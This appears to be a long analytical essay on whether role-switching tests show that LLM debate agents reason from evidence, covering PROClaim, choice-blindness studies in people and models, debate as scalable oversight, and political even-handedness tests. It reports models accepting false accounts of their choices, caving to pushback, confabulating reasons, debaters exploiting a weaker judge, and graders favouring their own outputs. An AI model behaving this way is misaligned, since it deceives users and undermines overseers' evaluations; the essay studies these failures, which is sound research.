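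*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) shows why a transcript is poor evidence of whether a model is stuck on its first answer. The system stores an agent's stance outside the language model, as a number from −1 (against) to +1 (for). A separate program extracts the arguments from each message, scores their strength from 0 to 1 and updates the stance. The system then gives the model the number and instructs it to write accordingly.

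Two settings control the update. Anchoring, *a*, is the weight on the arguments the agent started with, and evidence uptake, *u*, is the weight on arguments that arrive later. Each argument contributes ln(1 + strength × weight), with a plus sign if it supports the proposition and a minus sign if it opposes it. The program adds these up to get a total, L, and converts it into a stance:

stance = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

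Suppose an agent has one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and then hears an opposing argument of the same strength. If *a* is 0.7 and *u* is 0.4, its stance is about +0.08. If *u* is 1.0 instead, its stance is −0.07, so the agent ends up on the opposing side.

Yang and colleagues varied the settings in 15-round debates on compulsory voting, using an earlier version of the rule. With anchoring (*a*) at 0.7, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini ended at +0.81 when uptake (*u*) was 0.2 and at −0.49 when it was 1.0. With uptake at 0.4, the agent ended at −0.37 when anchoring was 0.2 and at +0.80 when it was 1.0. The agents that ended at +0.81 and +0.80 would probably have sounded equally stubborn, but the first had largely ignored its opponent's arguments, while the second had put too much weight on its own.

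These debates don't show that ordinary agents are anchored, because the researchers chose the rule and imposed its result on the model. But we can use the rule in a thought experiment. If an agent with anchoring set to its maximum read ten arguments for compulsory voting, it would end up in favour. If its memory were then wiped, as in a state reset, and it read ten equally strong arguments against, its stance would flip to the exact mirror image, even though the agent is as anchored as the system allows.

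### What the reset test can still find

A defender of the test could reply that an agent repeating its earlier statements was never the main worry. Users may care more about a model that already believed a treatment works before the test began and will say so whatever evidence the documents contain. A reset leaves that belief in place and makes it easier to study, because it removes the agent's earlier speeches as a rival explanation. If the agent argues well for one side and poorly for the other, whichever side comes first, its own transcript cannot be the cause.

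This is a good reply, and there is independent evidence that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. But PROClaim's published scores would not reveal such a belief, because they are averaged by starting role over a mixture of true and false claims. A model that believed the truth about every claim would have to argue against its belief in the first debate for some claims and in the second for others, so the average would hide most of the pattern. The researchers would need to report separately how well each agent argued for the side it favoured when asked neutrally.

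Even then, arguing one side better than the other is not necessarily a fault. Models learn about medicine from much the same literature that PROClaim searches, so a model's prior belief will agree with the evidence on most claims.

### Reading a failed switch

A switch can fail in several ways, and each has causes that have nothing to do with being stuck.

- The agent refuses to argue the new side. It may have a firm belief, but developers also train models not to produce health misinformation, and a refusal could come from that training alone.
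- It concedes points to its opponent. This could be a prior belief showing through, the overreaction to criticism that Kumaran and colleagues measured, or an accurate response to a good argument.
- It argues for the new side, but weakly. The documents may offer little support for that side, the model may be a poor advocate, or two rounds may be too few to build a case.
- It makes its old case again. After a reset, this suggests a belief from training, an incomplete reset or simple confusion about which side it is on. Confusion is quite likely with a negatively phrased claim like the one about heart damage.

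A bias towards rejecting claims could also help to explain DeepSeek-V3.2's lower average for consistency. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their judges were too ready to reject claims, and they link the Plaintiff's slightly higher rate of concessions to the same bias. If the debating models share it, DeepSeek-V3.2's switch from attacking claims to supporting them was harder than the opposite switch.

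The cause of a low consistency score also affects what a user should do with it. PROClaim lowers its confidence in a verdict when the score is low, which is reasonable if the agents were confused. But if an agent failed because the evidence for its new side was very weak, the failure is a reason to be more confident in the verdict.

Private ratings might help separate what a model believes from what it argues. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models rate their chances of winning after each round across 60 debates, with the ratings hidden from their opponents. If a model always gave itself poor odds on one side of a claim, however well it argued, the ratings could reveal a leaning that isn't apparent from its speeches. But models tend to be overconfident about winning, as the title indicates, so the ratings may differ little between sides.

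A more direct check is to run the second debate twice, once after a full reset and once with the first debate in the context, presented as the agent's own words. Both runs should use the same documents, speaking order and number of rounds. If the agent argues badly only when it can see its old speeches, they are the likely cause. If it argues equally badly in both runs, the cause is the model, the evidence or the task. PROClaim's experiments include a version without a role switch, but none that switches roles and keeps the transcript.

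## What does a successful switch show?

Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the heart-damage case in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the appendix that describes it, they conclude that the agents were not parroting and had built "valid, evidence-grounded arguments" for their new sides, but in the main text they cite it as a sign of "sensitivity to positional prompts rather than evidence-grounded reasoning".

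The less flattering interpretation comes up when the paper compares PROClaim with simpler systems. GPT-5-mini was right 85.8% of the time when it was given about 19 documents and called once for a verdict, while the full courtroom was right 81.7% of the time. The paper responds that a single call is less trustworthy because "such models" will argue for opposite conclusions depending on how someone frames the task. But the model in the case study was also GPT-5-mini, working as one of PROClaim's lawyers. Changing sides easily can hardly count in its favour there if it makes the model less trustworthy when it works alone.

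Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "evidence-grounded". An argument is grounded in one sense if it cites real, relevant studies, and both of GPT-5-mini's speeches more or less do. A conclusion is grounded in a stronger sense if different studies would have changed it. The case study can't show this stronger grounding, because the program assigned both conclusions. The authors come close to saying so when they write that the agents were "selectively marshaling evidence based on task instruction". They also say that the grader should check whether an agent uses evidence "consistently or opportunistically", and selecting evidence to suit one's instructions can fairly be called opportunistic.

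However, the claim about positional prompts is also too strong. GPT-5-mini argued for both sides because it was instructed to act as a lawyer for each, whereas its task in the single-call comparison was to reach a verdict. A model might argue for any side it is assigned and still base its verdict on the documents when asked for one. Chowdhury and colleagues compare their test to making a lawyer argue the opposing brief, but a lawyer's skill at this would be very little evidence of how she would vote on a jury.

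### Which explanations predict a pass?

A result is better evidence for one explanation than for another if it is more probable under the first. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) presents this rule as the law of likelihood and credits it to the philosopher Ian Hacking, writing in 1965. If a result is equally probable under both explanations, it gives no reason to prefer either.

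PROClaim's premise is that an evidence-driven agent can argue either position comparably well. Even if this is true, a successful switch shows that an agent reasons from evidence only if agents that ignore the evidence would fail.

Suppose there are three kinds of agent:

- An *evidence-follower* will argue either side if told to, but its verdict depends on the documents when someone asks neutrally.
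- A *pure advocate* will also argue either side, but its neutral verdict does not depend on the documents.
- A *stuck agent* can argue only one side well, perhaps because of a belief from training.

Suppose also that 90% of evidence-followers, 95% of pure advocates and 10% of stuck agents pass the test. The advocates do slightly better because they have no view of their own to overcome. These figures are invented, as is the assumption that all three kinds are equally common. After a pass, the probability that the agent is an evidence-follower is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.10), or about 46%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

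| Kind of agent | Before the test | Chance of passing | After one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-follower | 33% | 90% | 46% | 37% |
| Pure advocate | 33% | 95% | 49% | 63% |
| Stuck agent | 33% | 10% | 5% | almost 0% |

One pass nearly rules out the stuck agent. It also raises the probability of an evidence-follower from 33% to 46%, but only because stuck agents become less likely. A pass slightly favours the pure advocate over the evidence-follower.

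More testing doesn't help. If an agent passes on ten different claims, and we treat the results as independent, the probability that it follows the evidence falls to 37%. It falls only because we assumed pass rates of 90% and 95%, and nobody has measured that gap. If both kinds of agent passed 90% of the time, they would remain equally likely after any number of passes.

The example also favors PROClaim by assuming that an agent stuck only on its earlier text passes 10% of the time. After a state reset, that agent would no longer be stuck, so it should pass about as often as the others. If we raise its pass rate to 90%, a pass changes each of the three probabilities by at most two percentage points.

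### What a pass does support

In the heart-damage case, a pass still suggests that GPT-5-mini was not locked into one side and could find evidence for the other side in the documents. The model also followed its new role, which is harder than it sounds when the claim is a denial.

These abilities matter in a debate system because the judges need to hear the best case for each side, including the wrong one. A model that could argue only for what it already believed would be of little use when assigned the other side. A role-switching test is a sensible way to screen for the drift towards an opponent's position that worried Carro and colleagues.

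But none of this shows that GPT-5-mini would base its own verdict on the evidence, because it was not asked for a verdict in either debate. Suppose the model learned in training that COVID-19 can damage the heart, and would give that answer even if all 21 documents reported the opposite. It could still have written both speeches, arguing for that answer as Defense Counsel and against it as Plaintiff Counsel because that was its assigned role.

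### Should a pass raise confidence in the verdict?

PROClaim also uses the test to draw a conclusion about the claim. When the agents switch sides well, the program adds 0.10 to its confidence in the judges' verdict. Arguably, it should lower its confidence instead, because if two models can each make a strong case both for and against a claim from the same studies, the studies probably don't settle it very clearly. Chowdhury and colleagues say nearly this about the heart-damage case, writing that the literature "genuinely supports multiple framings".

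As another invented example, suppose half of all claims are clear-cut and half are contested, and the judges are right about 95% of the clear-cut claims and 70% of the contested ones. Their overall accuracy is then 82.5%. Suppose also that the agents switch well on 60% of the clear-cut claims but 90% of the contested ones, where there is more to say for both sides.

After a good switch, 60% of claims are contested, and the judges are right 80% of the time. After a poor switch, only 20% are contested, and the judges are right 90% of the time. A well-calibrated system would lower its confidence a little after a good switch and raise it after a poor one, but PROClaim does roughly the opposite.

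The authors' best reply is that the judges, not the lawyers, decide the case. In their discussion of heart damage, they write that the verdict depends on how the panel synthesizes the whole record, not on advocacy alone. The consistency score would then measure whether the contest was fair. If both models argued properly for both sides, the judges have read the strongest case against their verdict and still reached it. The authors describe a score below 5 as a breakdown in the debate, and a garbled debate gives judges less to base a verdict on. The authors could add that PROClaim already allows for contested evidence, since a split vote among the judges lowers its confidence.

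This is a reasonable defence, and it means that a good switch could be a sign of a fair hearing, which makes the verdict more trustworthy, or of balanced evidence, which makes it less so. Chowdhury and colleagues could test which effect is larger by comparing the accuracy of verdicts that have consistency scores of 7 or more with the accuracy of the rest, but they do not report this comparison.

Their calibration check doesn't settle it either, because they varied the weight on the judges' agreement but not the bonus. Its results also give the bonus little support. Of the 118 predictions, 90 had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 87 of those (96.67%) were correct. Another 20 had a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and 19 of those (95%) were correct. A bonus of 0.10 can move a verdict from the lower group to the higher one, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

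### Choice blindness in people

GPT-5-mini's speech was specific and well cited, but it may not have come from weighing the evidence. In choice blindness experiments, people give detailed reasons for choices they never made, even though nobody has asked them to play a role.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting every later report of suspicion.

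Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for real choices and those they gave for swapped ones. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, which could not have led to their original choice. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them.

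The human experiment closest to a role switch concerned moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with a dozen statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

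When the experimenter asked for explanations, 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but even at the ends of the scale, participants missed 31.4% of them.

The researchers also asked raters to judge each speaker's position from the transcript alone. For unaltered answers, the raters' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the speakers' ratings. For reversals that the speakers had accepted, the estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false position. Speeches given after accepted reversals therefore fitted the false positions at least as well as ordinary speeches fitted real ones. PROClaim's consistency grader also works from transcripts, so it has no more evidence than the raters had about where a speaker's reasons came from.

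Some researchers doubt that participants in such experiments are blind to the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of people choosing between colour photographs on a screen. Pupils tend to widen with surprise, and these widened after swaps whether or not the participants reported them. When the researchers later revealed the trick, the 41 participants correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had not reported. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces and 23 participants, the figure was 29%, so true blindness may be more common with some kinds of material.

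It makes little difference to role-switching tests who is right. In the first of these experiments, ten people reported none of the swaps at the time. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen, and nine had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. If these people knew that the choice was not theirs, they were doing roughly what an advocate does, and their fluent reasons were no better evidence of how they had chosen than if they had missed the swaps.

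### Choice blindness in models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people and language models. The 50 human participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, a kind of judgement that developers use to train models. In four trials each, the page that asked for their reasons displayed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to object to 91% of these swaps.

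Wu also traced where people's explanations came from. Only 21% clearly drew on the swapped answer, whereas 34.5% drew on the answer the person had originally chosen. Most of the others were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". An earlier choice can evidently still shape people's reasons even when they do not object to a swap.

In the main experiment on language models, fifteen models each chose between two answers and explained why. The experimenter then misstated the choice, writing "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak.

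In one example, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier relative of PROClaim's DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted the false statement. It had first preferred Response B because it steered the conversation towards practical steps, and had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it wrote that A was focused and clear, while B introduced a confusing tangent. This resembles the treatment of the autopsies in the heart-damage case. But DeepSeek-V3 rarely made this mistake, detecting 99 of 100 false statements in a pilot.

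The models had an advantage over the human participants because their first reply was still in their context. When Wu reduced that reply to a label without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its context still contained the label contradicting the experimenter. One model accepted the false statement less often, and six still detected nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that some models were matching the experimenter's words against their earlier reasoning, while others were rereading the two answers. After a state reset, a debating agent has no earlier reply to check, so it would have to rely on the documents.

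Models can also invent reasons for single words they didn't choose. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while 19 open-weight models were writing their answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. Gemma 3 27B explained that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "rowboat" as if it had made the mistake itself.

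This test was very harsh, though, and used only fairly small models. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. The program also kept replacing "the" in any attempts to explain what had gone wrong, which would make a correct diagnosis hard to write.

Some evidence suggests that models can tell their own words from words inserted by someone else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unlikely word into a model's reply, and the model normally said it was an accident. When they also inserted a representation of that word into the model's internal activity from before the reply, the model claimed it had meant to say the word and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal states.

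All these experiments involve some deception about what the person or model did earlier, whereas PROClaim openly tells its agents which side to argue. One condition in Wu's experiment is more comparable: the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Many of these models had almost never accepted a false account of their own choice, so they gave in despite being able to tell what they had chosen. PROClaim directly instructs its agents to change sides, with no earlier choice in view, so we should expect nearly all of them to comply, whatever they would have concluded from the documents.

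## Should a model that follows the evidence argue both sides equally well?

PROClaim assumes that a capable agent should argue comparably well from either position. Researchers who study debate as a way of supervising AI usually assume the opposite. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* in 2018, expected that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a model that works from the evidence should do worse when defending a false claim, and arguing both sides of a settled question equally well would be a bad sign.

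Their first experiment shows how evidence could have this effect. Two programs argued about a picture of a handwritten digit, one for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal, and the debaters could not invent any. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when six pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked them. A picture of a 7 has more pixels that fit a 7 than fit a 4, so a debater arguing for a 4 soon runs short of pixels that support its claim.

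A fixed evidence pool should limit an agent in much the same way. Suppose 18 of 21 studies find that a drug works. An agent can still argue that it doesn't, but it has only three studies to cite and 18 to explain away. It can hide this imbalance only by misdescribing or omitting studies, and only if the judge doesn't look them up.

Chowdhury and colleagues could answer that "comparably well" refers to skill. A good lawyer with a hopeless case may argue it as well as anyone could and still lose. Both assumptions might then be right, because an agent could argue both sides with equal skill even if one case was stronger.

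To measure skill, though, a grader has to know how good a case the documents allow. Duplicate bridge solves a similar problem by having several pairs play the same cards and comparing pairs that held the same hand. In PROClaim, both models argue each side of a claim, but the grader compares each model's performance on one side with its own performance on the other, rather than with the other model's performance on the same side.

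### True and false answers in debate experiments

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debaters who had read a story that the judge could not see. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story, and the judge chose between them. The debater with the correct answer won 76% of the time with language-model judges and 88% with human judges. Without a debate to read, language-model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that extra skill helped the debaters with the correct answer more than their opponents.

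Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again helped judges who could not see the source text. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

The models in both experiments are well out of date, and later results have been mixed. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does. They also cite Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems went up, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

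The true side can also win most debates without being easier to argue, because the judge may already pick the right answer before reading the debate. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 84.9% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% of the time afterward, a gain of only about 5.5 points. Reading the debates lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

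The same researchers showed how much the judge's opinion can matter. They had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge the debates, telling some to hold a correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners once existed, and others to hold the incorrect one. Debaters defending the true statement won 93.4% of the time before judges told to hold the correct belief and 8.1% before the others. The speeches were the same, so using the win rate to measure the strength of the arguments would have led to opposite conclusions depending on the judge.

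One result from this study counts against the premise that lying is harder. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as judges, a judge who was alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive in this setting, though the pattern reversed when the panel consisted of different models. The result is fairly weak evidence about debaters, because it comes from judges talking among themselves, with beliefs the researchers had put in their prompts.

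### When a model argues against its own opinion

A debater who believes the wrong answer is not lying when it defends that answer, and might argue as well as an opponent who believes the right one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* raises this problem for the earlier experiments, which recorded whether an answer was correct but not whether the debater believed it. It therefore uses questions with no agreed answer and measures each model's beliefs before any debate.

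The researchers began with 250 causal and moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model became inconsistent, leaving 145 of the original 300.

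The remaining answers followed stable patterns. For example, when keeping a promise would have meant breaking the law, the models consistently favored obeying the law. The researchers describe their method as relatively weak, and it can't distinguish a stock answer learned in training from a considered view. That distinction hardly matters for a role-switching test, because either one could make a model argue worse for the other side.

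Next, every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each debate twice, once with the arguments in each order, which made 24 verdicts per question. The researchers used these verdicts to calculate Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. Overall, o3 was well ahead at +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had +12.9, and the other two were below zero.

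The researchers then calculated separate ratings for debates in which a model argued for its own belief and those in which it argued against that belief. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did especially badly when they argued against their beliefs. The effect also appeared in consultancy, a set-up in which a single model tries to persuade a judge who asks it questions.

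A second measure gave the opposite result. The researchers paired arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief on the same question, and showed them to GPT-5-chat without revealing which was which. For each pair, GPT-5-chat picked the clearer argument, the more relevant one and the one with better evidence. It tended to pick the arguments that went against the model's belief, particularly for clarity and relevance. These arguments also attacked the opponent more.

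The researchers suggest that the effort of lying often leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, and that readers may mistake elaboration for quality. They admit that this may not apply to language models. A simpler possibility is that models write more carefully when arguing for an unpopular view, in order to address likely objections, but the experiment tests neither explanation.

When models could choose which side to argue, they often switched to the judge's side if the prompt described a judge whose values conflicted with their beliefs. Without a description, they rarely argued against their own beliefs. So even the side an agent chooses to defend may reflect its audience more than its beliefs.

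### Why persuasiveness and quality can diverge

The two measures assessed different things. Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates, including rebuttals, and chose a position, while GPT-5-chat read single arguments and chose the better-made one. A reader can find an argument clear, relevant and well supported and still think its conclusion is wrong.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, also seems to have tended to favor the same side of a question regardless of which models were debating. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, its verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time on average. If this figure is the share of verdicts that went to the side that won more often, a judge who decided 24 verdicts by coin toss would have scored about 58%. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

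This makes their main result harder to interpret. Because each model argued both sides of every question, the overall ratings do not depend on which side was easier, but the separate ratings for belief and disbelief can. Suppose all four debaters and the judge lean the same way on a question, as models trained on similar text often might. Whoever argues for the shared opinion will usually win, and it will look as if models are more persuasive when they believe what they say. If the debaters and judge shared an opinion on every question, a judge that picked its favourite side 84.5% of the time would give sincere debaters a large advantage even if sincerity had no effect on their speeches.

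There are signs that something like this happened. Six pairings on 145 questions make 870 possible contests, but after the researchers balanced the sides and left out ties, only 185 remained for the statistical test. In most of the others, each model presumably won when it argued the side that the judge preferred. To address this, researchers could look only at questions on which the judge's own neutral answer is the opposite of the debater's belief. If debaters still won more often when they argued the side they believed, the effect would be much more convincing.

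The quality result is less open to this objection. If GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' opinions, that should have biased it towards the arguments they believed, but it preferred the arguments they did not believe. The researchers do not know how much its opinions influenced its choices.

An agent can therefore be weaker on the side it disbelieves by one measure and stronger by the other, so "comparably strong" means little until someone specifies the judge and the question. PROClaim's consistency grader scores speeches, which is closer to what GPT-5-chat did than to picking a winner. It could easily give a model full marks for a case that would have lost in front of a judge. A model might even get equal marks for both sides despite two real differences, if it wrote more polished speeches for the side it disbelieved and more convincing ones for the side it believed.

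### The advantage of speaking second

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also reports debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. This gives the second speaker an extra chance to attack, and the last word. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about half of the 290 debates in each pairing. It won far more than half in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

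*Beyond Inefficiency* found an advantage for the first speaker, so which speaker benefits probably depends on the models and the format. If replying is an advantage in PROClaim, where the Defense always speaks second, both models will seem better at attacking claims than at supporting them, even if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Having both agents write at the same time would avoid this, provided the judge reads the arguments in both orders. If a courtroom format needs replies, each model can argue each side twice, once speaking first and once speaking second. With two models, this takes four debates per claim instead of the two in PROClaim.

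### Political questions, where equal treatment is the goal

Many political disagreements are about values, which the evidence does not settle. Whether someone asks a chatbot for the case for higher taxes or the case against, they have reason to expect a good answer. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who used Claude for the election wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. A model that argued better for one side could influence those votes.

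Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for this, called Paired Prompts. The tester sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for example to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and for the Republicans'. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the two replies on three things:

- even-handedness, meaning that both replies are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence
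- opposing perspectives, meaning that a reply acknowledges the other side's arguments
- refusals

A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low on even-handedness. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Differences of a point or two mean little because the models ran with different settings and system prompts. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model.

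Even-handedness scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

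In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many pairs of mirrored prompts or which grader Anthropic had used. It ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company rated them even-handed on between 34 and 36. These results are compatible with 99%, but a model that was even-handed on only 95% of pairs would still have about a one-in-six chance of passing all 36.

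The grading is fairly reliable. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85% in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. A grader that makes this mistake in a role-switching test would give a good mark to an agent that avoids arguing its new side.

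Paired Prompts is very close to a role-switching test with a complete state reset. One model gets opposite assignments in separate conversations, and another model compares the results. It differs mainly in having no opponent, no fixed set of documents and only one reply per side. Yet Anthropic treats a high score as a sign that the model is fair to users with different politics, which is a much weaker conclusion than Chowdhury and colleagues draw. A model could get 99% by writing equally good essays for any two positions, regardless of the evidence for either.

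On a factual question, arguing both sides equally well can be a fault. If a model wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, users would rightly complain about false balance. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and be accurate on every topic. These aims can conflict within the test. Some prompts are requests for research that supports a political position, and the grader checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong. Where the research favours one side, an accurate model would lose points unless it padded the weaker case or trimmed the stronger one.

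### Which pattern would be informative?

It would help to run the test on both settled and open claims and compare the gap between the two sides. The scores below are invented and rate the strength of an agent's case out of 10, averaged over several judges and both speaking orders. The side listed first is the true one for settled claims and the one the model favours when asked neutrally for open claims.

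| What determines the strength of the speeches | Settled claim | Open claim |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | 8 and 4 | 7 and 7 |
| The assignment alone | 8 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
| A belief from training | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |

If the documents clearly favour one side of a settled claim but an agent argues the other side equally well, evaluators should check whether it misdescribed studies or left out inconvenient ones. The judges may also be unable to tell a good case from a bad one. A stronger case for the favoured side is more reassuring, but it could come from either the documents or the agent's prior belief, since the two usually agree on settled claims.

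If an agent argues one side of an open claim much better than the other, the gap suggests a belief from training, since the documents don't favor either side. If it argues both sides equally well, it may be keeping to the documents, or it may argue both sides of any claim equally well, whatever the evidence. Only the first row of the table has a gap on settled claims and none on open ones, so the test needs both kinds of claim.

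The tester must decide which claims are settled by some means other than looking at the debates, such as asking specialists who have read the same documents. The claims must also be worded carefully, because when a claim is ambiguous, like the one about heart damage, both lawyers may argue well only because they are arguing about different things.

Even the pattern in the first row would not show that an agent's own verdict follows the evidence. An agent that argues any side but cites its sources honestly would get the same scores, because it too would have only three studies to cite when arguing the side that the other 18 are against.

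## How far can the consistency score be trusted?

PROClaim's consistency score can mean at least three different things, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't report checking whether their grader measures any of them accurately.

### Three meanings of one number

Chowdhury and colleagues say the grader is supposed to check for contradictions, failure to adopt the new role, and uneven use of the evidence. An agent can easily do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

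Suppose the evidence on a cold remedy consists of two trials. One had 2,000 patients and found no benefit, while the other had 40 patients and found that they recovered a day sooner. Three invented agents argue against the remedy, then for it:

| Agent | Against the remedy | For the remedy | Even use of evidence | No contradiction | Takes the new side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | "The large trial found no benefit." | "The small trial found faster recovery." | Low | High | High |
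| Two-faced | "Forty patients are too few to show anything." | "The trial of 40 patients proves that it works." | Low | Low | High |
| Reluctant | "The large trial found no benefit and deserves more weight." | "The small trial found faster recovery, but the large one deserves more weight." | High | High | Low |

Any of these agents could score 7 out of 10. The reluctant agent treats the evidence most fairly, but it could lose marks for "leaking" its old case. The selective agent could score very well because everything it says is true and it never contradicts itself.

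In the heart-damage case, GPT-5-mini was closest to the selective agent, because it stopped mentioning the two studies that compared patients with and without COVID-19 once they no longer helped its side. DeepSeek-V3.2 was closer to the two-faced agent, since it now scrutinised claims it had previously defended. The grader counted this as consistency, but an advocate would scrutinise whatever the opponent said, even without applying the same standard of evidence to both sides.

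The grader also gave "inherently opposing" arguments as one reason for withholding full marks. The test requires opposing arguments, so no agent could avoid that deduction by arguing better.

According to an appendix, the score rates the stability of the whole debate, not of each agent. Yet each agent has its own score in both the case study and the paper's averages. If the program uses a separate rating of the whole debate to award its confidence bonus, we can't tell from the published averages how often debates earned it.

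### What is known about the grader

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 did the grading. This matters because an appendix says that the models that argue are kept separate from the models that evaluate, which is untrue if DeepSeek-V3.2 was the grader.

The paper prints its instructions to the lawyers, judges, critic and expert witness, but not those to the consistency grader, so a reader can't tell which of the three meanings the grader applied. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report a comparison with human graders or how much the score changes when the grader scores the same debates again. The grader ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in its output, so scoring a debate again could move it across the threshold for the bonus.

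The one published example of the grader's work is not reassuring. DeepSeek-V3.2 described biomarkers as "definitive" and later as "surrogate markers". The grader called the inconsistency minor and attributed it to the tension between adversarial roles. The roles are always adversarial, so that reasoning would excuse almost any contradiction. The grader could instead have tried to reconcile the two descriptions, for instance by saying that troponin is definitive evidence of injury but only a surrogate for injury caused by the virus.

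### Do models favour their own work?

If DeepSeek-V3.2 was the grader, it graded its own speeches. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own work even when the criteria are objective. They used instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, and coding problems with automatic tests. Twelve models judged their own outputs and each other's. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed output when it was their own.

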